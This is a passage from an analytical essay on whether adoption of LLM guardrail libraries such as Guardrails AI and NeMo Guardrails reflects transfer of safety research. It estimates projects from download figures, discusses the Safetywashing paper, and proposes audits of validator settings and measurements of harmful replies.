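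*Prompting Frameworks for Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does separate tools that control the content of a model's output from those that control its structure. It puts Guidance under structure and Guardrails AI under content, alongside NeMo Guardrails, in a group it describes in terms of privacy, security, relevance and accuracy. The two surveys therefore differ on Guidance, which the other treats as a safety guardrail, but both put Guardrails AI on the safety side.

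Hu, Dong and Huang (2024) go furthest in *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models*, writing that Guardrails AI implements "structured safety protocols" through detailed XML specifications. XML is the notation in which developers originally wrote the library's rules, including the length and link rules in the bank-run example. A developer could write a toxicity rule in XML, but the notation doesn't make the rules protective. Guardrails AI describes validators more modestly, as "quality controls" for model output.

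These three papers are also not fully independent. Hu, Dong and Huang all co-wrote the survey by Dong, Mu and colleagues, so two of the three classifications come partly from the same people.

None of this matters much in a literature review, where a sentence per tool is normal, but it would matter if someone used the classification to count projects with safety guardrails. Suppose 1,000 public projects use one of the six tools in the survey, and 600 of them use it only to get JSON output. A count based on the table would be 1,000, when the true number was at most 400.

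Treating the adoption of guardrail libraries as a measure of safety impact would be a mistake, but no published tally seems to have made it. The closest example is probably Harvey's purchase announcement. Harvey called Guardrails AI a security platform and gave its download figure, but didn't claim that the downloads showed how much harm the library had prevented.

### From downloads to projects

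A rough calculation shows how much a download count leaves open. It starts with Harvey's figure of 250,000 downloads a month and multiplies it by four shares. All four are assumptions, chosen only to show how the arithmetic works:

| Step | Assumed share | Few safety users | Many safety users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly downloads | | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Separate, real installations | 10% | 25,000 | 25,000 |
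| Deployed in a working application | 20% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Run a content-safety check | 10% or 60% | 500 | 3,000 |
| Run one that came from safety research | 50% | 250 | 1,500 |

Each share applies to what is left after the previous step. Raising the safety share from 10% to 60% increases the result from 250 projects to 1,500 without changing the number of downloads, so someone who knows only that number can't tell the two cases apart.

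The other shares are at least as uncertain. If most downloads come from teams whose servers rebuild a program 20 times a day, real installations could be as low as 0.2% of the total. Suppose they lie between 0.2% and 20%, the deployed share between 10% and 40%, the safety share between 10% and 60%, and the research share between 20% and 80%. These ranges give an estimate of between 1 and 9,600 projects. Even if we knew the exact safety share, the highest estimate would still be 1,600 times the lowest. Whether people use the library for format or for safety is thus only one of several things we would need to know.

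Of the 21 content-safety validators in the catalogue, only Llama Guard and Shield Gemma are named after published safety models. Others may also draw on safety research, particularly the toxicity classifiers. But a developer could run the checks for leaked system prompts and leaked secrets without using anything from a safety paper, since, according to Guardrails AI, the first uses approximate text matching and the second looks for common patterns.

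The calculation also omits the last condition, so a project that runs Shield Gemma but leaves it on `noop` counts in the final row although it blocks nothing. One project might be a student's experiment while another serves a million customers, so even an accurate count of projects would be a poor guide to how many people the research protects.

The numbers look better for NeMo Guardrails. Its 479,164 downloads give about 3,800 projects, using the same assumptions for installation, deployment and research but a safety share of 80%. That higher share is also an assumption, but it is reasonable for a toolkit whose catalogue is mostly about safety. Dong and colleagues note its built-in moderation and its checks for invented facts. LLM Guard supports the case for research transfer about as well, at least if security research counts as safety research.

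Even NeMo Guardrails isn't purely a product of safety research. According to Dong and colleagues, the toolkit turns a user's message into a list of numbers, finds the most similar stored examples, and uses them to choose the next step in the conversation. This is a sensible way to build any chatbot, including a parcel delivery assistant that only needs to stay on topic.

### Installed for format, ready for safety

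A developer who installs Guardrails AI to validate JSON has already done part of the work of adding a safety check, because a toxicity validator runs in the same loop. Without the library, the developer would first have to find a classifier, connect it, and decide what the program should do when a reply fails the check.

This is a real benefit that a count of current safety users would not include, but it is only potential transfer until somebody adds the check. The resources needed vary by validator. A word list needs almost none, while Shield Gemma requires a server to run a two-billion-parameter model.

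Old versions of public code could show how often projects that installed Guardrails AI with only format checks added a content-safety check within a year. A researcher could compare that rate with the rate among similar projects that validated JSON with Pydantic alone. If the rates were 5% and 2%, the library might account for up to 30 extra safety checks per 1,000 projects. Some of the difference could have another cause, since developers who already expected to need safety checks may have preferred Guardrails AI from the start.

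Because model providers now offer native structured output, fewer developers will probably install Guardrails AI to get JSON and then come across its toxicity validators. Those who still install it may be more interested in safety on average.

### Reliability and safetywashing

Another reply is that reliability is part of safety. If structured output makes software more reliable, then perhaps research on it should count as safety research, even if its inventors called it something else.

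Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, give a reason to be careful about counting adoption as transfer of safety research. They use the title word to mean presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. They compare AI with computers, where people can usually tell a faster machine from a more secure one. If speed and security were as hard to separate as capability and safety are in AI, a company could present extra speed as security research. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents. But the same systems could do more damage if misused, and accidents would have become rarer anyway as models improved. They want safety research to achieve something that general improvements would not.

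To measure the problem, they gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general ability, which was a weighted sum of its results on 12 tests of skills such as mathematics and reasoning. They chose the weights that best captured the differences between the models, and the score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether the models that ranked high on this score also ranked high on various safety benchmarks.

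Two benchmarks of "alignment", meaning giving answers that people prefer, had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with general ability. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so these alignment benchmarks were about as closely tied to general ability as one ability test is to another. A company could therefore improve its results on them just by training a bigger model.

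Nobody seems to have run this analysis on schema compliance. In Verma's experiment, the GPT-5.6 models broke the schema much less often than the older GPT-4o, as one would expect if compliance improved along with general ability. But Claude Sonnet 5 failed more often than Sonnet 4.6, mostly because it put a code fence around its JSON.

Constrained decoding can make a weak model's output as valid as a strong one's, so enforced validity may hardly depend on the model's ability. By the standard of Ren and colleagues, that would be a low correlation with ability. But they point out that a low correlation doesn't make something a good safety benchmark. A spelling test could also have one. Their method can identify a measure that merely follows general progress, but it can't show that a measure is about safety.

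Structured output often seems to make a model more capable. In the PICARD experiments, the smallest model with the method answered slightly more database questions correctly than the next larger model without it (65.8% against 65.3%). A company would want this improvement even if no query could hurt anyone.

The reliability argument therefore shows that format checks can make applications safer, as the refund limit clearly does, but not that adopting them counts as transfer of safety research. An estimate of how much harm guardrail libraries prevent should include these checks, sorted by what the developer needs them for. But a study of whether safety researchers' work reaches developers should leave them out, because developers would have had these methods even if the field of AI safety had never existed.

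### What to count instead

Better measures would track individual checks instead of whole libraries. Separate download counts for each validator on PyPI would be a start, but they would not show which ones people run.

NVIDIA's usage data come closer to showing how a guardrail library is used, because they cover which built-in features are active. NeMo Guardrails sends NVIDIA a report when a program starts the library and further reports at intervals while it runs. The repeated reports could help distinguish deployed applications from short experiments, which would soon stop sending them. If NVIDIA publishes adoption trends from these data, they would be the first direct evidence of how any guardrail library is used.

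These reports describe the deployment, not individual requests, so they can't show whether a check ever stopped anything. NeMo Guardrails can also produce running statistics on its behaviour, as NVIDIA's *Metrics for Guardrails* explains, but NVIDIA recommends these for tracking service levels, capacity and costs. A company would have to add its own records of harmful replies.

For Guardrails AI, a researcher could audit the settings in public code. The important details are easy to miss, as in this example:

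```
guard = Guard().use(
    ShieldGemma2B,
    policies=[ShieldGemma2B.POLICY__NO_HARASSMENT],
    score_threshold=0.5
)
```

A search for the validator's name would count this project as protected. An auditor would notice that the developer didn't specify an action for failures, so the default `noop` applies, and that the check covers harassment but not hate speech. The audit would need to record which validators each project loads, what happens when they fail, which policies and thresholds they use, and which research, if any, each validator came from. The research source has to be recorded only once per validator, so covering the 65 in the catalogue would take a few days.

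A random sample of 400 projects would be enough to estimate the share that use guardrail libraries for safety to within about five percentage points. That could narrow the assumed range of 10% to 60% to something like 30% to 40%. Private companies might still differ from people who publish their code, so covering them would require a survey of the named libraries' users.

A company could measure outcomes by using the `noop` setting to run a toxicity check on real replies without blocking any, then having people read a sample. Suppose the check flags 500 of 100,000 replies, and the readers find that 50 of these are harmful. They also read 2,000 of the 99,500 unflagged replies and find one harmful one, which suggests the check missed about 50 in total. Blocking flagged replies would then stop roughly half of the harmful ones, but would also block 450 harmless ones. An estimate based on a single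 missed reply is very uncertain, so a real study would need a much larger sample of unflagged replies.
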